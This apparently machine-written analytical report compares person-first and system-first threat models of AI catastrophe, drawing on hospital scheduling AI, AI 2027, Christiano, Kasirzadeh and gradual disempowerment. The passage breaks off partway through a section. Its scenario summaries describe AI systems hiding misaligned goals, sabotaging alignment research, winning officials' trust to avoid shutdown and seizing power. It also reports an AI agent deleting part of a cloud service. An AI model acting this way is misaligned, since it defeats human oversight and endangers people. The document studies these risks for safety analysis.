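# Individual victims or whole systems: where AI catastrophe threat models start, and what that does to their priorities

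## What is an AI threat model, and what does it mean to start one from a person?

An AI threat model describes how a particular harm from artificial intelligence could come about. It covers where the danger starts, the steps from there to the harm, what the harm is, and who or what suffers it. Researchers have built such models both for an abusive partner listening in through a smart speaker and for human extinction. A threat model need not be a forecast. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, compares building one to NASA's preparation for a space mission, in which engineers look for failures plausible enough to deserve attention without trying to prove that any will happen.

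An analyst can start a threat model from one patient, worker or voter and work back to the causes of that person's trouble, or start from an economy, a state or a population of AI systems and work forward to what its behaviour will eventually do to people. No one has settled whether this choice changes which AI risks people notice, rank first and act on. The question matters in practice because nobody who works on AI catastrophe can pursue every risk at once.

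### The parts of a threat model

The term "threat model" comes from computer security. Shostack (2025), in *Who Are “We”?*, gives the industry's usual method as four questions: what a team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did the job well. In security, an attacker usually causes what goes wrong, and some AI researchers reserve the term for such cases. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, treat threat modelling as the branch of risk modelling that deals with adversaries. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) avoids the word "threat" because some AI risks have no clear threat actor. Bales uses the term more loosely, for a cluster of harms such as disinformation and inequality that make one another worse without anyone planning the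 result. This report uses the looser sense because only that sense includes catastrophes that nobody intends.

Touzet and colleagues say a well-formed scenario should contain the initiating hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the intermediate events in causal order, the points where safeguards may work or fail, and the final harm. Their list has no separate entry for who or what is harmed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) includes one, called the "target", and also has the modeller choose a type of harm and a unit to measure it in. For cyberattacks, the choice was economic damage in US dollars. That is a sensible way to compare attacks on very different companies, but if a hacked hospital postpones a patient's operation, the patient enters the model only as a cost, if at all.

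The *unit of analysis* is the thing whose condition an analysis tracks, which can be a person, a company, a state or humanity. A *person-first* threat model starts with a specific person who is harmed and works back to the causes. A *system-first* threat model starts with how an economy, institution, state or population behaves and works forward to the harm.

Both definitions combine two choices that safety engineers treat separately: the unit of analysis and the direction of reasoning. A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of causes that could produce it. An event tree works forwards from a triggering event through the success or failure of each safeguard. Reasoning backwards does not require starting from a person. The sample fault tree in Touzet and colleagues starts from a destabilised election, and one AI developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating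 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), derives its threat scenarios from a list of catastrophic outcomes. So if person-first analysis does find different risks, the difference could come from starting with a person or from reasoning backwards.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly pure system-first method. Assessors start from properties of an AI system, such as its capabilities and specialist knowledge, and trace pathways outward through its contact with other systems and its surroundings until the effects spread through society. The paper treats the two ends of this chain, the model's inner workings and the spread through society, as harder to interpret than the middle, where the system meets its immediate setting. A nurse's or a patient's contact with an AI tool falls in that middle, which may make person-first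 models easier to get right but also more likely to stop too early.

Security engineers have long disagreed about where a threat model should start. *Software, Attacker and Asset-centric Approach for Improving Security in System Development Process* (2020) separates analyses that begin with the design of the software from those that begin with an asset such as a database. *The analysis approach of ThreatGet* (2021) adds that the choice and valuation of assets depend heavily on which stakeholders take part. The closest existing method to person-first modelling is *human-centred threat modelling*, which looks for threats to people, whereas older practice looked for threats to a system. *SoK*, by Usman and Zappala, reviews 78 such papers and defines the method as identifying how people perceive and respond to risks to themselves. It excludes threat models that researchers designed without talking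 to the people concerned. That criterion would rule out a person-first model of an AI catastrophe, because nobody has lived through one. Studying people's perceptions can also miss losses they suffer without noticing.

### One scheduling failure, described twice

Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026) relays a Wired report about HCA Healthcare, the largest hospital chain in the United States. Since 2023, HCA has introduced Timpani, an AI scheduling tool developed with the data company Palantir, at roughly 130 of its 190 locations. Nurses allege that the tool routinely assigns too few people, or too few experienced people, to a shift. Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse and union leader in Florida, recalled shifts on which all four of her colleagues were junior, so she delayed care for the sickest patients while guiding her colleagues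 through milder cases. HCA replied that nursing leaders, not the software, make the final decisions.

In a hypothetical case from a shift like that, a seventy-year-old patient's breathing gets worse at three in the morning. The one experienced nurse is two beds away, showing a new colleague how to set up a pump, and she reaches him forty minutes late. An analyst who starts from that delay asks why the ward had only one experienced nurse, who could have changed the rota, and whether anybody tried. The resulting account includes the delay, the man's fear, and the order in which things failed, but not how often this happens, whether the old rota was worse, or whether the same software prevented a shortage on the floor above.

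For the chain, the same night is one entry among thousands. Managers can see hours filled, overtime, and shifts below the minimum. Suppose the software counts nurses but ignores their experience. An analyst who works forward from that rule can see what no patient could, that the same flaw weakens many hospitals on the same weekend, and can also see any benefits. But a shift with five nurses, four of them new, counts as full, and the forty minutes aren't recorded unless the man dies or complains.

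Some people leave even less trace than he does. *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor* (Landymore, 2026) reports complaints from UK patients who gave up on seeing a doctor because an AI receptionist could not understand them. A practice that counted only booked appointments would miss these patients.

None of this makes the patient's side more truthful. Wired's account rests on Retzloff and five nurses at other locations. *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool* (Twenter, 2026) also describes complaints from several locations. If the nurses remember correctly, such shifts occur. But six accounts are not enough to estimate how often they occur across 130 hospitals, or to determine how much of the fault lies with the software rather than the managers who approve its schedules. That would require HCA's own records, including data on staff experience.

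The unit can also be something between the person and the network, such as a racial group, and older work on appointment scheduling shows how much that choice may matter. In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues found that state-of-the-art scheduling systems, which minimised the overall cost of the schedule, made the Black patients in their data wait about 30% longer than the other patients. An average can hide such a gap. In a made-up example where nine patients in ten wait 20 minutes and the tenth waits 26, the mean wait is only 20.6 minutes. As Santa Clara Magazine's *Unhealthy AI* explains, the team then changed the objective so that the scheduler minimised the wait of whichever racial group was expected to wait longest. The disparity disappeared, at a similar schedule cost. This is evidence that the choice of whom to track can change a result, but it concerns an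 algorithm's objective rather than a human analyst's judgement. Somebody also had to suspect the disparity before anyone could write it into the objective.

### Real people, invented people and numbers

Retzloff is a real person who requested 50 specific shifts over four months. She says the software gave her different ones more than half the time. If she is right, she is an *identified victim*, a particular person whom others know to be suffering or facing a harm, whether or not they know that person's name and story.

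*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a study for the AI Now Institute, opens with Susan, a fictional nurse whom Wells and Park describe as a composite of what real nurses experienced. She arrives for a seven o'clock shift she had asked not to work, after failing all week to find anyone who could override the scheduling system. By the next morning she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI, and a patient has thrown a shoe at one of them.

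The patients behind the 30% figure are another kind of victim. They are *statistical victims*, people who will probably be harmed but whom nobody can identify in advance. Based on the figure, Black patients with appointments next month will probably wait longer as a group, but we can't tell from it which of them will lose an afternoon.

Susan is fictional and Retzloff is real, though Susan is described in more detail than most real victims. Nobody can check Susan's story, compensate her or send her money, and she cannot object to how she is portrayed. She could also have been written as a nurse who likes her schedule. Psychologists have studied the *identifiable victim effect*, the reported tendency to help an identified victim more than statistical victims in equal need. Even if the effect is real, it concerns help for someone in need, and a reader who knows that Susan is fictional has nobody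 to help. A character in a story about an AI takeover in 2040 is even further from a real victim, because the character stands for people whose misfortune may never happen. Findings about real victims might carry over to invented ones, but that needs its own test.

### Sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment

The largest harms this field studies are *existential catastrophes*, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Debate about how AI might cause one focuses mainly on two kinds of scenario.

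In an *acute takeover*, AI systems seize control from humans quickly and against their will. In the usual scenario, one very capable system, or several working together, seeks power and overcomes human resistance.

In *gradual disempowerment*, humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, without any coordinated seizure of power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, who developed the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that the loss could become effectively irreversible.

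That argument depends heavily on permanence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of ever regaining it. Susan's week without anyone to override the scheduler resembles an existential catastrophe in that a means of correction is missing, but it doesn't meet that standard even on a small scale, because a hospital can still drop a supplier. Extending her case to the whole of society requires a mechanism and further assumptions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, identifies one assumption they share, which is that technical progress in AI continues without interruption.

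### Noticing, ranking and acting

The claim that a threat model's starting point changes its "priorities" is too vague to test. Prioritising a risk means noticing it, ranking it against others, and acting on it, and a change at one step may not carry over to the next.

Security engineers already use separate tools for noticing threats and ranking them. *Threat Me Right* (Turk, Talas and Hutchings, 2025) describes how a team might find threats with a checklist called STRIDE, whose letters stand for kinds of attack such as spoofing and tampering, and then score them with another tool called DREAD. DREAD gives each threat between 1 and 10 points for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, and adds them up. A threat that would ruin one person's life might score 10 for damage and 1 for affected users, while a nuisance that would reach everybody might score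 3 and 10. If the other scores are equal, the nuisance ranks higher, with 13 points to 11 across those two categories. An analyst who started from the ruined person would have noticed the first threat but would still rank it lower, because DREAD scores how many people are affected.

Noticing a harm does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. For *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice*, Usman, Zou and Zappala (2025) interviewed 23 researchers who study threats to people, and heard about structural barriers to turning their findings into changes in policy or design. The researchers were all from North America and Europe and were describing their own work, so the interviews offer reasons for failure but not a failure rate.

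Each step therefore needs its own evidence. Researchers can study noticing by giving two groups of analysts the same AI system and comparing the harms they list. They can study ranking by giving both groups the same list of harms and comparing how they order it. For acting, they can look at budgets, laws, donations and changes to products. The fact that people donate more after reading about one child is little evidence of whether an analyst would have noticed the danger to that child.

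### Discovery and persuasion

An analyst can use a person to find out what might go wrong, or to convince an audience of something the analyst already believes. Usman and Zappala describe threat modelling as a process of discovery in which the people at the centre are the experts on their own situation. Susan serves a different purpose, because although she appears on the first page, before the inventory of hospital AI tools and the institutional analysis, Wells and Park created her from experiences that nurses had already reported. She can make those experiences vivid and show how they accumulate within one shift, but she can hardly reveal a harm that no nurse mentioned.

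A threat model does not start from a person if its list of harms was complete before the person was added. In that case, the person is there to illustrate the harms or persuade readers. That is a legitimate use, but its success is measured differently from that of using a person to discover harms. Discovery succeeds when it finds a real harm that the analyst would otherwise have missed, even if that harm is dull to read about. Persuasion succeeds when it convinces the audience, which it can do even if the harm is rare or never happened. Evidence that stories about individuals persuade people is therefore not evidence that starting from individuals is a good way to find harms.

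### Why the starting point might matter, or might not

Nobody seems to have asked one group of analysts to start an AI catastrophe threat model from a person and another to start from a society, then compared their rankings. There are good reasons to think both that the rankings would differ and that they would be similar.

One can argue that the starting point makes no difference, because a finished threat model includes both the causes of a catastrophe and its effects on people. Engineers draw "bow-tie" diagrams with a critical event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. An analyst who fills in the whole diagram should get the same picture from either side. The argument is stronger for extinction, which kills everyone, so the analyst can start from any person. Extinction's rank among threats then depends mostly on its probability, which the analyst can't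 learn from any one person's life.

However, analysts rarely fill in the whole diagram, because they run out of time and data. Touzet and colleagues recommend using scenarios to decide which pathways are worth quantifying, so a harm left out of the scenarios is unlikely to be quantified later. This could matter most for gradual disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* allows for a future in which humans are numerous and materially prosperous but have permanently lost their say over where civilisation goes. An analyst who asked what was hurting one comfortable inhabitant of that world might well find nothing, as might an analyst who tracked only economic growth.

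## Whose losses do the best-known AI catastrophe scenarios describe?

The best-known AI takeover scenarios mostly follow companies, governments and AI models, although one might expect stories with something like villains and victims to be about individuals. One might also expect the gradual scenarios to be about systems, and they do contain hardly any people, but they describe more of the harm that a person would notice at home or at work.

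*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes two ways humans could lose control to AI, one slow and one sudden. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a race to build superhuman AI, month by month in its later part. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that humans would by default lose control of any superhuman AI they built, and that this would threaten their survival. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh describes a catastrophe that builds up from smaller harms, and Bales describes a similar build-up from linked crises. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lays out causal chains instead of telling a story.

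The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the report's definition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) instead defines it by whether a person, a government or a company board can still set their own goals.

These works differ in who acts, whose condition the author tracks, whether any affected person appears, what counts as the final harm, and when ordinary people first feel it.

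| Scenario | Who acts | Whose condition it tracks | Does an affected person appear? | Final harm | When ordinary people first feel it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like* | Companies, public bodies and many AI systems | Society's ability to steer itself | Bob, a made-up voter | Humans lose control for good | No clear moment in the slow version; a cascade of failures in the sudden one |
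| *AI 2027* | A US company, its Chinese rival, two governments and a series of AI models | The models' abilities and loyalties, and the race between the countries | Company staff and officials; the public mostly as percentages | AI takeover, in the "race" ending | Late 2026, in the job market |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's central claim | Whoever builds superhuman AI, then the AI | Humanity's survival | Nobody in particular | Extinction | The claim names no point before death |
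| Kasirzadeh | Criminals, states, companies and many AI systems | The resilience of economic, political and military systems | Workers, households and citizens, as groups | Irreversible collapse of civilisation | Long before the collapse, through fraud, job loss and surveillance |
| Bales | People who misuse AI, and many others whose actions add up | The combined harm from several kinds of damage | A made-up pedestrian | Loss of humanity's long-term potential | Early, through separate harms such as cyberattacks |
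| *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* | Misaligned AI, harmful users, failing organisations or competitors | Humanity's survival, influence and capacity to recover | Not in its causal chains | Extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment | Depends on the chain; disempowerment need not begin with a disaster |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, definition | One or more general-purpose AI systems | Whether anyone controls the AI | No | Control that humans can regain only at extreme cost, or never | Not part of the definition |
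| *Reframing AI Loss of Control* | AI systems, through attack, persuasion or malfunction | Anyone or anything that sets goals | Yes, but only a generic one | The person or body can no longer set goals | At once, if they are the ones who lose control |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Companies, states and others that replace people with AI | The economy, culture and states | Workers and citizens, as groups | Permanent disempowerment, possibly extinction | As AI replaces people at work and elsewhere |

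Some of these entries are judgement calls, and nine prominent works are not a representative sample. But other works also focus on the AI. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews published threat models for loss of control, which mostly concern what AI systems can do, such as deceive people, write programs and plan far ahead, and whether they would seek power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise describes its fastest scenario for 2030 in terms of AI systems that match human remote workers and equal or surpass people at cognitive tasks.

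### The insiders of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has many human characters, nearly all of them insiders. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, as it trains a series of models, each helping to build the next. China steals one of them, Agent-2. A later model, Agent-4, turns out to have goals that conflict with the ones its makers tried to give it, and a whistleblower leaks the evidence in October 2027. In the "race" ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the model anyway. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 could perhaps launch an open coup, but humans might still shut it down, so it gains the trust of officials instead.

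The public appears mostly as statistics. Ten thousand people protest in Washington, OpenBrain's net approval falls to minus 35%, and one American in ten considers an AI a close friend. People outside the industry first feel the change in late 2026, when the market for junior software engineers is in turmoil. In October 2027, Agent-4 already runs much of OpenBrain's daily business, but unemployment has risen by only 1% in a year and is still well within its historic range.

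The scenario describes OpenBrain's own researchers more closely than any other ordinary people. They wake up each morning to another week's worth of progress, most of it made overnight by the AIs. They work ever longer hours and burn themselves out because they know these are the last few months in which their work will matter.

An analyst who started from a junior programmer without a job would find a real harm in this world but could easily miss the more dangerous one, because nothing in the programmer's life shows that Agent-4 is sabotaging research into its own goals. Starting from the system therefore works better if the future goes roughly as AI 2027 describes. Whether it will is very uncertain, and the story can't be evidence for it, because its writers decided where the danger would be. AI 2027 draws on trend extrapolations, about 25 tabletop exercises, and comments from more than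 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and technical work. People with that expertise know laboratories and governments well, so it isn't surprising that the story describes those in the most detail.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that vague statements are more likely to be true, but working a future out in detail gives people specific hypotheses to consider, even when any one of them is unlikely. The team also reports in *AI 2027* that writing out the whole scenario made them notice questions and connections they had not considered. If they are right, the benefit should come from the detail itself, so a month-by-month account of one household should turn up overlooked questions too.

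Yudkowsky and Soares's book also begins its extinction scenario inside a company. According to SuperSummary's study guide, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a firm called Galvanic finishes training Sable, an advanced reasoning model. *Book Review*, a largely favourable response to the book, says that "everyone dies" is meant literally.

### Bob, Alice and the contented investor

Christiano's slow failure starts from the gap between what people can measure and what they want. Suppose somebody wants Bob to vote for Alice. They can test many messages and use the ones that work. Trial and error helps much less if the aim is for Bob to work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because no quick measurement shows whether he got it right. Machine learning will make both tasks easier, but Christiano expects it to help far more with tasks whose results people can measure. Companies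 will then pursue profit, police forces will pursue low complaint figures, and legislators will pursue the appearance of solving problems, until these measures no longer reflect what they were supposed to stand for. Eventually humans can't correct the process, because the corrections depend on reasoning too complex for them.

The final harm in this account is to society, which loses any real ability to influence its direction. But several of the examples in *What failure looks like* concern one person. Christiano contrasts improving his reported life satisfaction with helping him live a good life, and increasing his wealth on paper with increasing his effective control over resources. He also imagines investors who own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, while their advisers manipulate them into believing they have done so.

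If an analyst interviewed one of those investors, the investor would say that everything was going well. A single investor can suffer this harm but can't report it. Starting from a person could still work, but only if the analyst also checked what had actually happened to the investor's money.

The sudden failure has another cause. Training tries out many patterns of behaviour and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence for its own sake would also score well, because doing a job well is a good way to gain influence. Training could therefore favour such systems without anyone intending it, and tests for good behaviour might only teach them to look good. They would be useful and apparently harmless until humans could no longer recover from many of them failing at once. A war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack might then start a cascade of failures, which everybody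 would notice too late to change course. Christiano also allows for a bloodless version, in which military leaders give an order and the automated institutions beneath them ignore it.

He says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, and that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be unlikely. But his essay does show that speed and unit of analysis can vary separately. Both failures are about human control over society, although one has no recognisable turning point and the other "probably results in lots of obvious destruction".

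### From a hacked refrigerator to a blackout

Kasirzadeh calls the usual takeover view the *decisive* hypothesis. On this view, superintelligent AI would cause an existential catastrophe through an abrupt, large-scale event. Her *accumulative* hypothesis is that smaller disruptions build up and wear down society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

The two hypotheses differ in how the damage spreads as well as in speed. In a decisive catastrophe, one superintelligent system disturbs everything connected to it, and each gain in power makes it harder to stop. In an accumulative catastrophe, many AI systems each do local damage, which spreads through particular parts of the economy, politics and the military. Trouble in one part makes trouble in the others worse.

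Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the story, AI assistants feed people propaganda tailored to their prejudices. Criminals break into smart mirrors and refrigerators to steal identities, small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, and convincing fakes make even private messages hard to trust. People assume someone is watching them and censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. AI profiling subjects some people to unwarranted scrutiny, often with no way to hold anyone accountable.

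Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents, leaving billions of people without electricity. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse, and people who have stopped trusting the news and one another struggle to restore order. Riots break out, regional conflicts grow into wars, and governments busy with their own crises can't organise a joint response. Kasirzadeh claims that such a collapse could be irreversible.

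Nearly everything before the blackout in MISTER is something a person could feel, which makes it the clearest case of individual harms building up to a systemic one. But the size of each person's loss doesn't determine how much a harm contributes to the collapse of civilisation. Criminals can use a refrigerator to steal its owner's identity, and they can also link it with millions of other devices to attack the power grid. The identity theft might cost the household its savings, while the household may never notice its refrigerator's small part in the grid attack, yet the attack matters more to the collapse. A careful analyst who started from the family could discover both harms by asking what else an intruder could do with the appliance, and might still rank them in the wrong order for preventing a collapse.

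The last step of the scenario is its weakest. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a regional crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but economies and supply chains recovered from it, so it does little to show that shocks last forever. She leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and proposes computer simulations to refine the hypothesis, so for now nobody can say how much unemployment or distrust would turn a blackout into the end of civilisation. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that all the feedback in her scenario makes things worse.

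The two hypotheses call for different responses. Kasirzadeh recommends addressing decisive risks with central controls, similar to those that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for trouble across a banking system. She wants both, with research on how social harms compound getting as much attention as research on superintelligent AI. Sector monitors would presumably treat harm to the family with the refrigerator as an early sign of strain in the system, rather than as a loss that matters in itself.

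### What Bales counts

Bales builds the linked-crises model from three claims: AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm; together, these harms will be much worse than the sum of what each would have been separately; and the total will cause, or amount to, an existential catastrophe. As an example of the second claim, a cyberattack on a hospital does more damage in a town where disinformation has led people to ignore the hospital's warnings.

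Bales assumes that no single actor comes to dominate the world, that change stays slow enough for humans to follow, and that no AI agent pursues its goal without limit. These assumptions exclude the usual ingredients of a sudden takeover. Because the argument depends on them, it shows only that a catastrophe might not need a takeover, not that a takeover is unlikely.

The claim about interaction also depends on how one divides up the harm. Bales notes that one could count Monday's disinformation and Tuesday's as two harms, but that this would be neither natural nor useful, and so divides harm by kind into cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents and lost wages. The list includes a pedestrian struck by a self-driving car to show that AI can hurt somebody without anyone misusing it.

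Dividing harm by person would reveal other interactions. Suppose a man loses his job to automation and, the next month, loses his savings to a phishing email written by AI. He is in far worse trouble than either of two people who each suffer one of those losses. The national figures for unemployment and fraud would be the same in both cases, so an analyst working from them would have no reason to suspect that the same people were suffering both harms. Starting with a person would help analysts notice such overlaps, which is probably the best argument the scenarios offer for doing so. Whether the overlaps would move a society closer to collapse is a separate question.

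*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* focuses even less on individuals. In its typical disaster, a hazardous use of AI has real-world effects that spread on a large scale, intervention and recovery fail, and the outcome is permanent. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. Extinction needs a separate argument, because people live in many places and circumstances and some may adapt.

That last requirement means considering individuals again, though not the usual victims. To show that everyone would die, an analyst has to explain the death of whoever is hardest to kill, perhaps a farmer on a remote island with her own well and seed. A patient in a city hospital would be among the first to suffer, but the analyst can learn almost nothing from that patient's case about whether the farmer survives.

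### A child in a takeover argument

Writers who warn of AI takeover can name a particular person who might die. Yudkowsky names a child, Nina, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 article for *Time* that calls for a shutdown of large AI training runs even at some risk of nuclear war. He writes that if governments changed policy that far, he and his partner would hold each other and say that a miracle had happened, "and now there's a chance that maybe Nina will live". He adds that such a large demand can succeed only if policymakers realise that business as usual means their own children will die too.

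Yudkowsky names Nina, a real child, to persuade readers of a conclusion he had already reached. The threat model doesn't start from her. Nothing about her life helps to explain how an AI would come to kill her, and the argument would be the same with any other child in her place, a substitution Yudkowsky wants politicians to make.

The distinction between identified and statistical victims is also hard to apply to extinction. If an AI were about to kill everyone, there would be no doubt about who the victims were, and each living person could name themselves as one.

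### Who acts and who suffers

People often sort AI threats by whether the danger comes mainly from humans or mainly from AI systems, and by whether it comes from one actor or many. A misaligned AI that plots against its makers and a terrorist group that uses AI to build a weapon are both single actors. A race between AI companies involves a handful of human actors, while gradual disempowerment involves so many actors that it could happen without anyone intending it. Sorting threats this way helps in choosing a remedy. Identity checks on customers, for example, might stop the terrorists but would do little about the race.

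Knowing whether agency in a scenario is concentrated or spread out doesn't tell a reader whether the losses will fall on individuals or whole systems. An abusive partner who listens in through a smart speaker is one agent harming one person, while Sable, in Yudkowsky and Soares's extinction scenario, is one agent harming everyone. The hospital patient who waited forty minutes for a nurse was one person, but responsibility for his wait was spread over software designers, managers and whoever approved the rota. In Christiano's slow failure, both the agency and the harm are spread across society.

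*Reframing AI Loss of Control* keeps the two questions apart by allowing whoever loses control to be an individual or a group of any size. An autonomous weapon can kill a single person, and an AI system could encourage someone to end their own life. A fault in a rail or internet service can stop a government or a company board from meeting to make decisions. This can happen without a power-seeking AI system. In December 2025, an AI agent called Kiro inadvertently deleted and rewrote part of Amazon's cloud service, causing a regional outage that lasted more than 13 hours.

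The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* would exclude most of these cases. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* prefers it for that reason, since catastrophic and existential cases call for different urgency and a different response. That is sensible for an emergency team with limited staff, but the choice of definition determines which cases reach the team. If a chatbot talked a man into suicide, he would have lost control completely in the broader sense, but his death would not be a loss-of-control incident in the narrower sense if the company could quickly switch the chatbot off.

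## How do a sudden AI takeover and a gradual loss of human influence look from one person's life?

A sudden takeover would do people obvious harm, while gradual disempowerment might leave them comfortable for decades. An analyst who starts from one person's life should therefore find the final harm of a takeover easier to identify. The causes of gradual disempowerment would probably be easier to identify than those of a takeover, because much of the gradual process would happen through changes to the person's work and finances, while most causes of a takeover never touch an ordinary person.

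### Why institutions look after people

Kulveit and colleagues ask why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. They call a system, whether a market, a government or an AI, "aligned" to the degree that it gives people what they want. They think today's institutions are fairly aligned for two reasons. People steer institutions on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also run on human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive and reasonably cooperative, however anyone votes. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

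In the economy, they put labour's share of American GDP at around 60% for over a century, and consumer spending at about 70%. Workers earn most of the money that consumers spend, so companies make what people want. If AI did the work more cheaply, people would lose those wages and most of their say over what the economy produces. This could happen without any company wishing people harm. A company that insisted on human staff would lose business to competitors that used AI, because they could copy a trained system for the price of the computing and wouldn't have to pay it a minimum wage. People would also stop learning skills that they expected machines to take over, so they would be replaced sooner.

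States have had reason to educate and listen to their citizens because they depend on them for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence helped push South Korea and Taiwan from autocracy to democracy. Even a dictator needs police who will obey, but AI could supply the tax revenue, the surveillance and eventually the soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues' main evidence is the *rentier state*, which lives largely on income such as oil money and can listen less to its citizens.

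The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always spread through people, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and even consume much of a society's culture, an ideology hostile to humans can spread without healthy humans.

The state may not rescue people from an economy that has stopped serving them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that power in one institution can just as easily corrupt another, as when tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape both laws and public attitudes. A rescue can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and supports everyone from the proceeds, people depend on the government instead of their employers, but the government no longer depends on them.

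On this account, recovery becomes impossible because people would have to strike, withhold taxes, vote or, as a last resort, revolt, and all of these work much better when somebody needs the people doing them. In the worst case, humans could no longer obtain enough resources to stay alive.

That last stage would require AI to gain a great deal of power. Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would need extremely strong forms of AI empowerment, and that the case for expecting those is speculative. The evidence from rentier states also fits the early steps better than the late ones. Oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so they can show what happens when a government needs its people less, but not when it doesn't need them at all.

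### Why obedient AI might not be enough

Much AI safety research tries to make each AI system do what its developers intend. Kulveit and colleagues think this would not stop a gradual loss of human influence, because that loss can happen while every system follows its instructions. An AI that faithfully serves an insurance company makes the company better at whatever competition rewards. If competition stops rewarding the company for employing people or pleasing them, a more faithful AI makes people lose influence faster.

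Davidson (2025) disagrees in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes. He thinks the convincing versions of the story either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few humans holding the power. Even if human work became worthless, he points out, some humans would still own the companies and machines, and aligned AI could invest their money for them. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50%.

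Part of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. Replying in the comments to Davidson's notes, one of the paper's authors calls an AI "aligned" if it does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants without getting them egregiously wrong. The author says gradual disempowerment could happen with AI like that, but not with AI that carried out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Davidson replied that even if AI were aligned only in the weaker sense, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. Testing a model in a laboratory can't settle this, because the two disagree about what competing companies and states would do with a model that passed.

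The same author expects AI systems to serve institutions rather than the people nominally in charge of them. If a government's AI served the president personally, a republic would turn into a dictatorship, and citizens and officials would resist. If it served the state, officials might end up approving decisions they no longer made.

### An invented claims handler in a takeover

Suppose a woman called Denise handles water-damage claims for an insurance company in Leeds. She is 46 and has a 14-year-old son, Callum. The people and events in this example are fictional.

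In the first year, Denise's employer installs an AI tool that estimates repair costs from photographs of wet ceilings. She closes thirty claims a week instead of twenty and gets home by six. That same year, an AI company on another continent trains a model whose goals differ from the ones its engineers intended, and their tests don't detect the difference. A rival government steals a copy. Officials who are afraid of losing the race decide against a pause, much as the committee does in *AI 2027*. If Denise hears about any of this, she hears it as a news item about trade with China. Three years later, the model's successors run much of the world's industry and several armies. One week in March, Denise and Callum fall ill along with everyone else in their street, and they die.

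An analyst who worked back from their deaths would get to the pathogen, then to the AI systems that released it, then to the training run and the race. But the evidence for every step beyond the pathogen would come from laboratory and government records. The explanation would be the same for a dentist in Lima as for Denise. Her own circumstances would matter only to whether a vaccine or a quarantine could have reached her in time.

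A bigger problem is that the analyst could work back from Denise's death only after someone had suggested that she might die this way. If he had interviewed her in the first year about how AI affected her, she would have talked about ceilings and shorter hours. So starting from a person can help organise an existing takeover threat model, but it is a poor way to come up with one.

### The same claims handler in a gradual loss of influence

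The gradual story begins with the same tool and the same shorter hours, and Denise's pay also goes up. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from economists' simulations, wages grow while machines take over the first tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. We would therefore expect her pay to rise in the first year whether the future turns out well or badly.

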